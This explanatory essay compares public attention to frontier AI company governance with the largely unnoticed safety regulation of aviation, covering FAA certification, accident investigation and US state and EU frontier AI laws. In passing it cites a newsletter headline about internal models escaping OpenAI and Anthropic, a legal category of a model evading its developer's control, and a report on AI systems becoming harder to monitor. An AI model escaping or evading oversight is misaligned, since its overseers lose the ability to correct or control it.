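# Public attention to AI company governance compared with safety regulation in aviation and other high-hazard industries

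## Two kinds of safety work, one quiet and one in the news

Aircraft manufacturers and developers of advanced AI systems both employ people to work out how a product could cause harm before it does. In aviation, the public rarely notices this work. When a manufacturer designs a new fuel valve, its engineers list the ways the valve could stick, leak or break, trace how each failure would affect the rest of the aircraft, and change the design where a serious failure is too likely. They record this failure analysis in a long technical document that specialists at the manufacturer and the aviation authority may read, but hardly anyone else knows it exists.

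The corresponding work on AI gets news coverage. A frontier AI company, which people in the field often call a lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Lab governance covers who, inside and around such a company, decides whether a model is safe enough to build, use or release, and by what rules. It includes the board of directors, the company's written safety policy and the tests that staff run on a model before release. In most industries these would be matters for lawyers and specialists, but changes in AI companies' safety policies were a national story in July 2026, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) covered divisions within the company, and its break with old allies in the AI safety movement, for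 Fortune's business readers.

The contrast is limited because air crashes get very heavy coverage. When an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the accident led the American news for days. But the routine engineering between crashes goes unnoticed, including much of the engineering that crashes prompt. Higgins gives an example in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Pilots in an earlier era sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear, and the industry responded to the resulting accidents by installing systems that warn the crew.

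### AI companies in the news, 2023 to 2026

AI lab governance first became a popular story in November 2023, over less than a week. On 17 November the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Unusually, the board of a non-profit controlled the business, and its duty to the non-profit's mission, that advanced AI should benefit humanity, came ahead of any investor. But the board could not enforce its decision. More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and on the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

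The law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review Altman's dismissal found that it resulted from a loss of trust between him and the directors, not from concern about product safety, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Many commentators had seen the affair as a fight between caution and commerce, but the best-known dispute in the history of lab governance may not have been about safety at all. It still drew attention to safety because it showed that the board had little practical power, even though its formal powers looked complete.

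Single employees have since had a comparable effect. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on social media that he was resigning from Anthropic. As Fortune (2026) reported, he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Fortune (2026) had noted the day before that earlier resignations of this kind were aimed mostly at OpenAI, but the political response to this one was new. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that by 10 September, people with knowledge of negotiations among three senators of both parties, speaking anonymously to the news site Semafor, were crediting the resignation as the main motive for an AI safety bill. Congress already had other reasons to act after a summer of security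 incidents, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had announced under headlines such as "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". The resignation may therefore have been the occasion for the bill more than its cause. Even so, it is difficult to picture one engineer's departure from an aircraft manufacturer, with no crash behind it, prompting three senators to negotiate a bill within two days.

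Anthropic was again the subject in November. On the 18th, the day before its shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose central sentence begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. Six days later, the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that it had more than 1,000 signatories and that Anthropic had meanwhile raised over $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges: that Anthropic warns of the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage; that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause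 development unilaterally; and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement's signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can hardly agree on how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and signing the statement does not require them to. Their shared complaint is about conduct, above all the use of a reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support. U.S. airlines decided long ago not to compete on safety, and Higgins asks when anyone last saw an airline advertise itself as safer than its rivals. A company that does promote itself as the safe one gives reporters and rivals a reason to check, and a story if they find problems. Some of the attention to lab governance therefore results from how the labs promote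 themselves.

The midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, are the broadest of these episodes and the hardest to interpret. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* for *Time*, linked Democratic victories to anger over data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. The campaign group Tech Oversight, in *The AI Election* (2026), found two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, and 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising on "tech accountability" in 2026. The comparison sets advertisements against races, and the group wants candidates to keep running on the theme. The theme is also much wider than AI, since the group's examples include an advertisement tying a governor to Elon Musk as one of President Trump's billionaire donors. But these flaws cannot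 explain so large an increase. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, put spending by AI-focused political committees at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the side that favours light regulation, whose large donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Poll results on how much voters cared about AI depended on the question. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In the network's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter can have several major concerns but only one most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is consistent with both. It reports that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most crucial one,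 and that large majorities opposed having one built in their own community. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3% is remarkable for a subject that would have registered at zero in 2024, but concedes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is probably right that AI played a part but does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

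Very little of this was about lab governance. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm that had reviewed Altman's dismissal, calls AI "a newly prominent issue" and says candidates campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that voters blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A voter can be angry about all of those without knowing that Anthropic has a written safety policy. The people who closely follow boards, policies and test results seem to be a smaller public of journalists, investors, researchers and legislators, so the claim that "the public" follows lab governance should be limited to them. The larger public still matters, because its anger gives this smaller group an opportunity to act. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask companies how they test models before release, although the firm helps clients prepare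 for such inquiries and so has some interest in predicting them. Hashim expects a bill in early 2027 with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, which would still need the president's signature.

### The basic terms

Aviation, nuclear power and chemicals are high-hazard industries, meaning that one failure can kill many people. People disagree about whether frontier AI is one too, which is part of why they disagree about how to oversee it.

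A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make and enforce safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has many of the same tasks in the EU. Their strongest tool is certification, a formal finding, made before a design is used, that it meets published safety requirements. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the authority has certified it, so the manufacturer must show that the design is safe. An authority that can only impose a fine after an accident is much weaker, even if its rules are identical.

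An independent investigator finds the causes of accidents but does not make or enforce the rules. In US aviation, this investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board. It is separate from the FAA because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault, and an agency that wrote a rule or approved a design is badly placed to report that the rule or approval was to blame.

A self-regulatory body is an industry-funded organisation that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without state supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which works under a federal agency. Unlike a company's own safety board, such a body uses inspectors from outside the firm they inspect. It also differs from a regulator because the firms it inspects pay for it and may have a say in who runs it.

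### Attention, trust and safety

Discussions of this subject often confuse attention, trust and safety, which can change independently. Attention is how many people follow a subject and how closely they follow it. Trust is people's readiness to rely on a product or institution without checking it themselves. Safety depends on how often the product does harm and how severe that harm is.

Public attention to flying peaks just after a crash, although the rest of the world's aircraft are as safe as they were the day before. Safety can also be poor when the public is paying little attention. The design fault behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 was present throughout the quiet years before them. Public trust is also a poor measure of safety. Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, yet some people are still afraid to board. Others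 board calmly without ever having thought about the FAA, which may reflect habit rather than trust.

The same caution applies to AI. A thousand signatures against Anthropic are good evidence that many informed people distrust the company, but weak evidence about what its models will do. Analysts can calculate deaths per journey for airlines because there have been an enormous number of flights and some have ended in disaster. The catastrophe the signatories fear has not happened, so analysts can't calculate a similar rate for AI, and both alarm and reassurance have to rest on tests, arguments and the companies' conduct.

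Why does aviation safety work get so little public attention, and what would frontier AI need for its own safety work to get as little? A common answer to both questions is that aviation has rules and inspectors the public trusts, while frontier AI has no equivalent. This answer combines two claims, that these institutions make flying safe and that people stop paying attention because they trust them. The first could be true and the second false, in which case a good AI regulator might make the technology safer without taking it out of the headlines. Low public attention is also desirable only if the industry is safe, since an industry can go unwatched because nobody has discovered its problems yet.

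There are three main positions on what AI needs. One is that a public regulator should have the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses aviation as his model for such a body. Another is that the industry should fund and run its own inspector, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them already work in the industry. The third position opposes any new AI regulator on the grounds that it would end up protecting the largest companies from competition. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, has made this charge against Amodei's approach, calling it "regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2026).

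## How aviation safety works between crashes

A new airliner needs official approval for its design, the factory that builds it, each aircraft the factory produces and the airline that flies it. In the United States, the FAA gives all four approvals and can refuse or withdraw any of them. The rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right, is a good example because rudder failures have caused disasters and led to rule changes. On many recent airliners, the pilots' pedals send electrical signals to computers, which command hydraulic actuators that move the rudder. Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new system of this kind.

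### Approving the design

The manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which certifies the design. The two sides agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory tests or test flights. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule for that design alone. Most manufacturers also want to sell in Europe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that where American and European requirements differ, these manufacturers must meet both or persuade one of the authorities to accept an alternative.

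For most systems on board, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Once the engineers have analysed how the rudder system could fail, they assign each failure to a class by severity. The more severe the class, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule, gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effects | Official term for the allowed frequency | Highest average probability per flight hour |
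|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

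Losing the cockpit display of the rudder's position might count as a minor failure, while a rudder that swung fully to one side just after take-off, without any command from the pilots, would be catastrophic.

The figure of one in a billion comes from the advisory circular, not the rule itself. The rule's current text, in force since September 2024 and published in the government's online eCFR, requires that each catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A separate definition describes an extremely improbable failure as one not expected to occur during the entire working life of all aircraft of a type. The circular does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance. The FAA also applies the figure with some tolerance, since a calculated probability up to three times as high can still pass. But it generally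 regards a calculation alone as insufficient, and a low calculated probability does not help if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The ban on single failures is stricter than the numerical limit, because the rudder's designers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They would normally fit several actuators with separate hydraulic supplies. If the pipes ran side by side, so that one burst tyre could cut them all, that would count as a single failure and the design would not pass.

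Hidden failures make the safety limit harder to meet. Suppose a rudder has a main control channel and a backup, each fails about once in 100,000 hours, and only the loss of both would be catastrophic. If both are working at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both during it is about one in 10 billion (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵), well within the limit of one in a billion. But if the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed is about 1 in 200 on an average flight. The probability of losing both channels then rises to about one in 20 million per hour, fifty times the limit. Checking the backup about every 20 hours would bring the probability down to the limit. A system that tests itself whenever the crew switches it on would achieve this without any work by mechanics.

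The FAA acknowledged that, before the 2024 revision, its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the combined probability of the hidden failures may not exceed 1 in 1,000.

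Some risks do not fit this method. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots and mechanics, so manufacturers consult pilots, engineers and specialists in human performance, and sometimes check their assumptions in a simulator. Because evacuations can begin in so many ways, the FAA requires particular design features for evacuation equipment instead of failure probabilities. It is also unclear whether testing can demonstrate a probability as low as one in a billion.

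### Where one in a billion comes from

British officials worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and for the national rules that followed it. The historical appendix to the FAA circular sets out their reasoning. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours. The officials estimated that about a tenth of these resulted from faults in aircraft systems, as opposed to causes such as weather or pilot error, so they wanted all system faults together to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

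10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The estimate that a tenth of accidents came from system faults was rough, and the officials chose the figure of 100 for convenience. They had found it laborious to analyse every catastrophic failure on Concorde to check the total. The FAA adopted the resulting limit in 1982 and has kept it since.

The limit suits a single failure better than a whole aircraft. A fleet of 2,000 airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 150 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, a particular catastrophic failure has about a one-in-seven chance of ever occurring in that fleet, which is roughly what "extremely improbable" means. But if 100 such failures were all at the limit, the fleet would have 15 catastrophes on average. Actual fleets do far better, because most failures in a good design are well below the limit and because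 the ban on catastrophic single failures removes many of the worst. The FAA says the numbers are not targets for the accident rate, and it justifies keeping them by the good record of aircraft built under the whole method.

### Software and company inspectors

Failure probabilities do not work well for software, which does not wear out. A program with an error will make the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise. Engineers cannot test every case in a complex system, because they may be unable to determine all the states it can be in. The FAA therefore looks at how developers wrote and checked the program. The usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a non-profit that brings industry and government together to write technical standards.

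DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst failure it could cause. The program that commands the rudder would be at level A, which has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the developer must do the checking. Level D, for software whose failure would be minor, has 26 objectives, and software with no effect on safety has none. Developers at level A trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and trace the code back to the requirements, so that every part of the program has a known purpose. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own. If the program moves the rudder only when hydraulic pressure is normal and two sensors agree, the tests have to show that changing either condition alone changes the outcome. This process gives good grounds for believing that the program does what its requirements specify.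 It does not give a failure rate, and other parts of the process have to catch requirements that were wrong from the start.

FAA employees do only part of the checking. Federal law lets the agency delegate compliance decisions to qualified private individuals, and large manufacturers have an "organization designation authorization", which lets a unit of their own engineers decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply. The FAA chooses what to delegate, so it might assess the most dangerous rudder failures itself and leave cabin fittings to the company unit. Certifying an airliner takes thousands of these decisions, and the people who know a new system best usually work for the firm that designed it, so the FAA would need a much larger and more specialised staff to do everything itself.

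The weakness of delegating FAA certification work to a manufacturer's engineers is that they judge their own employer's product. The two 737 MAX crashes led to severe criticism of delegation at Boeing, and in 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and forbids managers to interfere with their work.

### Building and flying the aircraft

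Once the design is approved, the manufacturer needs a production certificate. Before granting one, the FAA examines how the company controls its suppliers, inspects parts and records work. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate this step too, but it took the task back from Boeing for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and did not begin to return it until September 2025.

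These powers can cost a manufacturer a great deal of money. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day. It then limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

The airline needs its own operating certificate, and the manufacturer's safety analysis determines some of its duties. If the calculation for the rudder depends on someone checking the backup channel at set intervals, that check becomes mandatory maintenance for every airline that flies the type. FAA inspectors monitor whether airlines meet such duties. Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has also had to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards in its own operations, acting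 on them and checking that the action worked. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of an aircraft whose tail struck the runway during take-off, probably because the passengers were unevenly distributed in the cabin. The airline reviewed its whole boarding process and had flight attendants count the passengers and check their distribution before departure. The FAA's inspectors scheduled extra assessments to see whether the change worked. The FAA can revoke an airline's right to operate if the airline is unwilling or unable to follow the rules.

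### Reports of near misses

Crashes are now too rare to reveal most hazards, so the industry needs to know about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

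The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 in response. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA pays for the system but has NASA run it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received about two million reports.

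Airlines run similar programmes with the FAA. In 2017 a crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower, and reported it. They told investigators they had seen only the taxiway lights, and the investigation found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The FAA attributes the quick repair to the crew's openness, which a threat of punishment would have discouraged. It still takes legal action over reckless behaviour and flagrant violations.

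Crews can't report what they didn't notice, but data from the aircraft can fill some of these gaps. Flight recorders store thousands of measurements on every flight. Higgins describes how analysts use them to see, for instance, whether approaches to a particular runway are becoming too fast or poorly aligned, before anyone has an accident there. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme combines such data across companies. By 2018 it included 46 scheduled airlines, and the operators supplying its data accounted for 99% of US commercial air carrier operations.

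The main user of this information is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in 1997. A White House commission had just called for the rate of fatal accidents to fall by a factor of five within ten years. Slides the team presented in about 2008 show how it chose its priorities. Between 1987 and 1996, airline accidents and attacks worldwide killed 7,484 people. More than 60% of them died in accidents where the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or lost control in flight. Groups of 45 to 50 specialists reconstructed accidents event by event and identified over 450 contributing factors. They proposed more than 900 remedies, which the team reduced to a plan of 70 measures, including terrain warning systems, better pilot training and standard cockpit procedures.

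Shared data also shows when a fix has side effects. Terrain warnings had almost eliminated crashes into the ground on US passenger flights, but pilots reported that the systems sometimes gave false alarms, and crews were starting to discount the warnings. Analysts at ASIAS identified the conditions that caused the false alarms, the Team developed two measures against them, and reports of the problem fell.

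Airlines adopt the Team's measures voluntarily, but the FAA applies some pressure. Its inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the Team has identified, and an airline that has not may face closer surveillance.

### Accident investigation and repair orders

If the new rudder failed and caused a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would investigate. It relies on the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA for technical help but writes the findings itself. It can only issue recommendations, which the government must answer within 90 days and may reject.

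In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not at first explain why. In 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. In 1996 the crew of a third 737 fought an unexpected rudder movement and landed safely, which gave investigators an intact aircraft to examine and pilots to interview. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a valve in the rudder's hydraulic unit had most likely jammed in the Pittsburgh crash, making the rudder move opposite to the pilots' command.

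The FAA then issued airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or modify aircraft already in service. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply with an applicable directive, and other countries' authorities usually impose the same requirement on their own airlines. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to fit redesigned rudder controls to their 737s within six years.

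Changing the general rule for future designs took much longer. In 1999 the NTSB also recommended that all future airliners have reliable backup for the rudder's actuators and be able to land safely after a control surface jams. The FAA lists both among the recommendations that its 2024 revision addresses. Meanwhile, a series of expert groups studied the rules on system failures, partly to align them with Europe's, and the European agency adopted its version of the main changes in 2020. A regulator can act overnight on a known fault, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX 9 panels, and still take decades to change its requirements for new designs.

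Because the NTSB is independent of the FAA, it can also criticise the FAA. In 2025 it blamed the loss of the panel over Oregon mainly on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, but named the FAA's ineffective checks on the company as a contributing factor.

### Standards across borders

Airliners cross borders, so national rules would be of limited use without common ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards under a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. They cover areas including pilot licences, the airworthiness of aircraft and accident investigation. States write the standards into their own law and must tell ICAO where their practice differs. In return, they generally accept one another's certificates.

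ICAO can audit a country's safety oversight, but it cannot ground an airline. Stronger pressure comes from the countries that foreign airlines want to fly to. If the FAA finds that a foreign government does not meet ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. The European Union bans some foreign airlines altogether.

States comply unevenly even with the rules on accident reports, though the reports benefit everyone. ICAO's standards require states to investigate to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and to publish their findings, if possible within a year. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents more than 370 airlines, examined investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that only 63% of the reports met these obligations. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa. In November 2026 the association's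 safety director said that only about half of investigated accidents get a final report (Airways, *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports*, 2026).

### How the American system developed

Aviation companies asked for the first federal safety rules in the United States. Fatal crashes were common in the early 1920s, and industry leaders believed that flying would never become a large business unless the government set and enforced safety standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Safety did not improve quickly. Ouyang notes in *Stratospheric safety standards* that 1929 is still the worst year on record, with 51 accidents, a rate that would mean about 7,000 a year at today's level of traffic.

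The same department also investigated crashes, which caused a scandal in 1935 after an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's investigators blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation aids. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up a new authority with a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents, but the board lasted only two years. In 1940 President Roosevelt gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated fares, and one body was again both investigating accidents and writing safety rules.

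In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. No controller was responsible for keeping aircraft apart in that airspace, so crews had to look out for other aircraft themselves. After two more collisions in 1958, both between airliners and military jets, Congress created the FAA and gave it control of the airspace and the power to write safety rules. Accident investigation stayed with the Civil Aeronautics Board until 1967, when it passed to the new NTSB. The NTSB at first belonged to the Department of Transportation, as the FAA still does, and became fully independent in 1975. The investigator and the regulator were therefore not completely separate until 49 years after the first federal aviation law, and most of the steps towards separation followed a crash or a scandal.

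### The accident record

Flying has become much safer over the past half-century. Arnold Barnett of MIT and his co-author Jan Reig Torra measure the risk as deaths per passenger boarding. According to *Study*, an MIT News article on their work, the risk was 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, 1 in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017, and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by about 7% a year, enough to halve it every decade.

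IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, compared with an average of six a year over the past five years, and they killed 394 people on board. Two of them, the Air India crash at Ahmedabad and the collision near Washington, accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths. One or two fatal accidents can change a year's figures, so the five-year rate is more informative. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

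IATA's measure of fatality risk, 0.17 per million flights in 2025, is not comparable with Barnett's. It adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident, so a crash that kills everyone counts the same whether the aircraft held 20 people or 200. The measure is also easy to misread, as when Ouyang converts an earlier value of 0.11 into a flight every day for 25,214 years before a fatal accident becomes certain. Repeated flights never make an accident certain, and the chance of one over that many flights would be a little under two in three.

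If the average flight lasts about two hours, the world's airlines had roughly one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours in 2025. That is about a tenth of the rate the British officials assumed in the 1960s, and about equal to the limit they set for system faults alone.

Individual countries differ widely from these averages. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the group of countries with the weakest safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the group with the best, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. All these countries have the same ICAO standards, so the difference must come largely from how well states and airlines apply them, and from money, infrastructure and the age of aircraft.

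It is much harder to say how much each institution contributed to the improvement. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team projected that its 70 measures would reduce the risk of death on US airlines by 74% by 2020, but this was a forecast made when 23 of them were still unfinished. Its slides show that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 82% between 1996 and 2007, but don't separate the Team's effect from that of other changes. The FAA reports that fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the Team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry groups of this kind as "key to improving safety outcomes" in aviation. That may well be true of the joint effort, but these percentages are not enough to establish it.

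The measured improvement also depends on the dates chosen. Two crashes in 1996, in the Florida Everglades and off Long Island, killed 340 people, so a comparison that begins that year starts from a high death toll. But chance cannot explain the whole improvement, because it lasted. Accidents on US airliners killed two passengers between the crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo in February 2009 and the collision near Washington in January 2025.

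## What checks frontier AI companies at the end of 2026

An aviation authority can refuse or withdraw permission at every stage of an airliner's life. In the United States, a frontier AI company can train a new model, use it internally and sell access to it without permission from any safety regulator. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, and the companies have made voluntary commitments. The table shows how far these laws and commitments covered the jobs of an aviation authority as of December 2026.

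| Function | What exists for frontier AI | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each company writes its own safety framework. California prescribes the topics, and New York and Illinois will follow. The EU requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks. | Yes, but companies choose most of the content |
| Approving a model before release | No authority does this. Government institutes and private groups test some models. | No |
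| Inspecting | The European Commission can evaluate models. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators. | In the EU, and in Illinois from 2028 |
| Receiving incident reports | California and the EU require reports now, New York and Illinois from January 2027. | Yes, for a narrow range of incidents in the states |
| Investigating | No body has this as its main task. Companies examine their own incidents. | No, though the Commission can demand information |
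| Ordering a withdrawal | The Commission can act within the EU. The three state laws give officials no such power. | Only in the EU |
| Coordinating between countries | Some governments and companies have signed the Paris Call. The United States and China have taken steps towards an incident hotline. | No |

### Standards that companies write for themselves

A frontier AI company's main safety document is its framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such documents, but nobody could enforce the promise.

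California gave the frameworks legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework on ten topics, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they use outside assessors and how they manage risks from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their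 risk assessments and the results.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. Unlike the FAA's guidance on aircraft failures, SB 53 sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and it lets each company choose the thresholds at which it will act.

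The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only while the company keeps it in the framework. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If it does so, the law permits even a change as large as Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitments.

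New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The final version dropped a ban, in the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

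The EU's AI Act covers more models and has much larger penalties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the company's revenue. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

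| Law | Main dates | Models covered | Deadline for incident reports | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
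| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Duties for new models since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations for the systemic-risk duties | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

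For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. One violation in California could cost it $1 million, or 0.005% of its sales.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are in effect a national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. This is convincing for disclosure, because anyone can read a framework published for California, but less so for safety, because two companies can both comply with the laws while their frameworks differ widely in strictness.

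### Testing, audits and evaluators inside the company

Government experts test some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. A company that disliked the results could release its model anyway and refuse access the next time.

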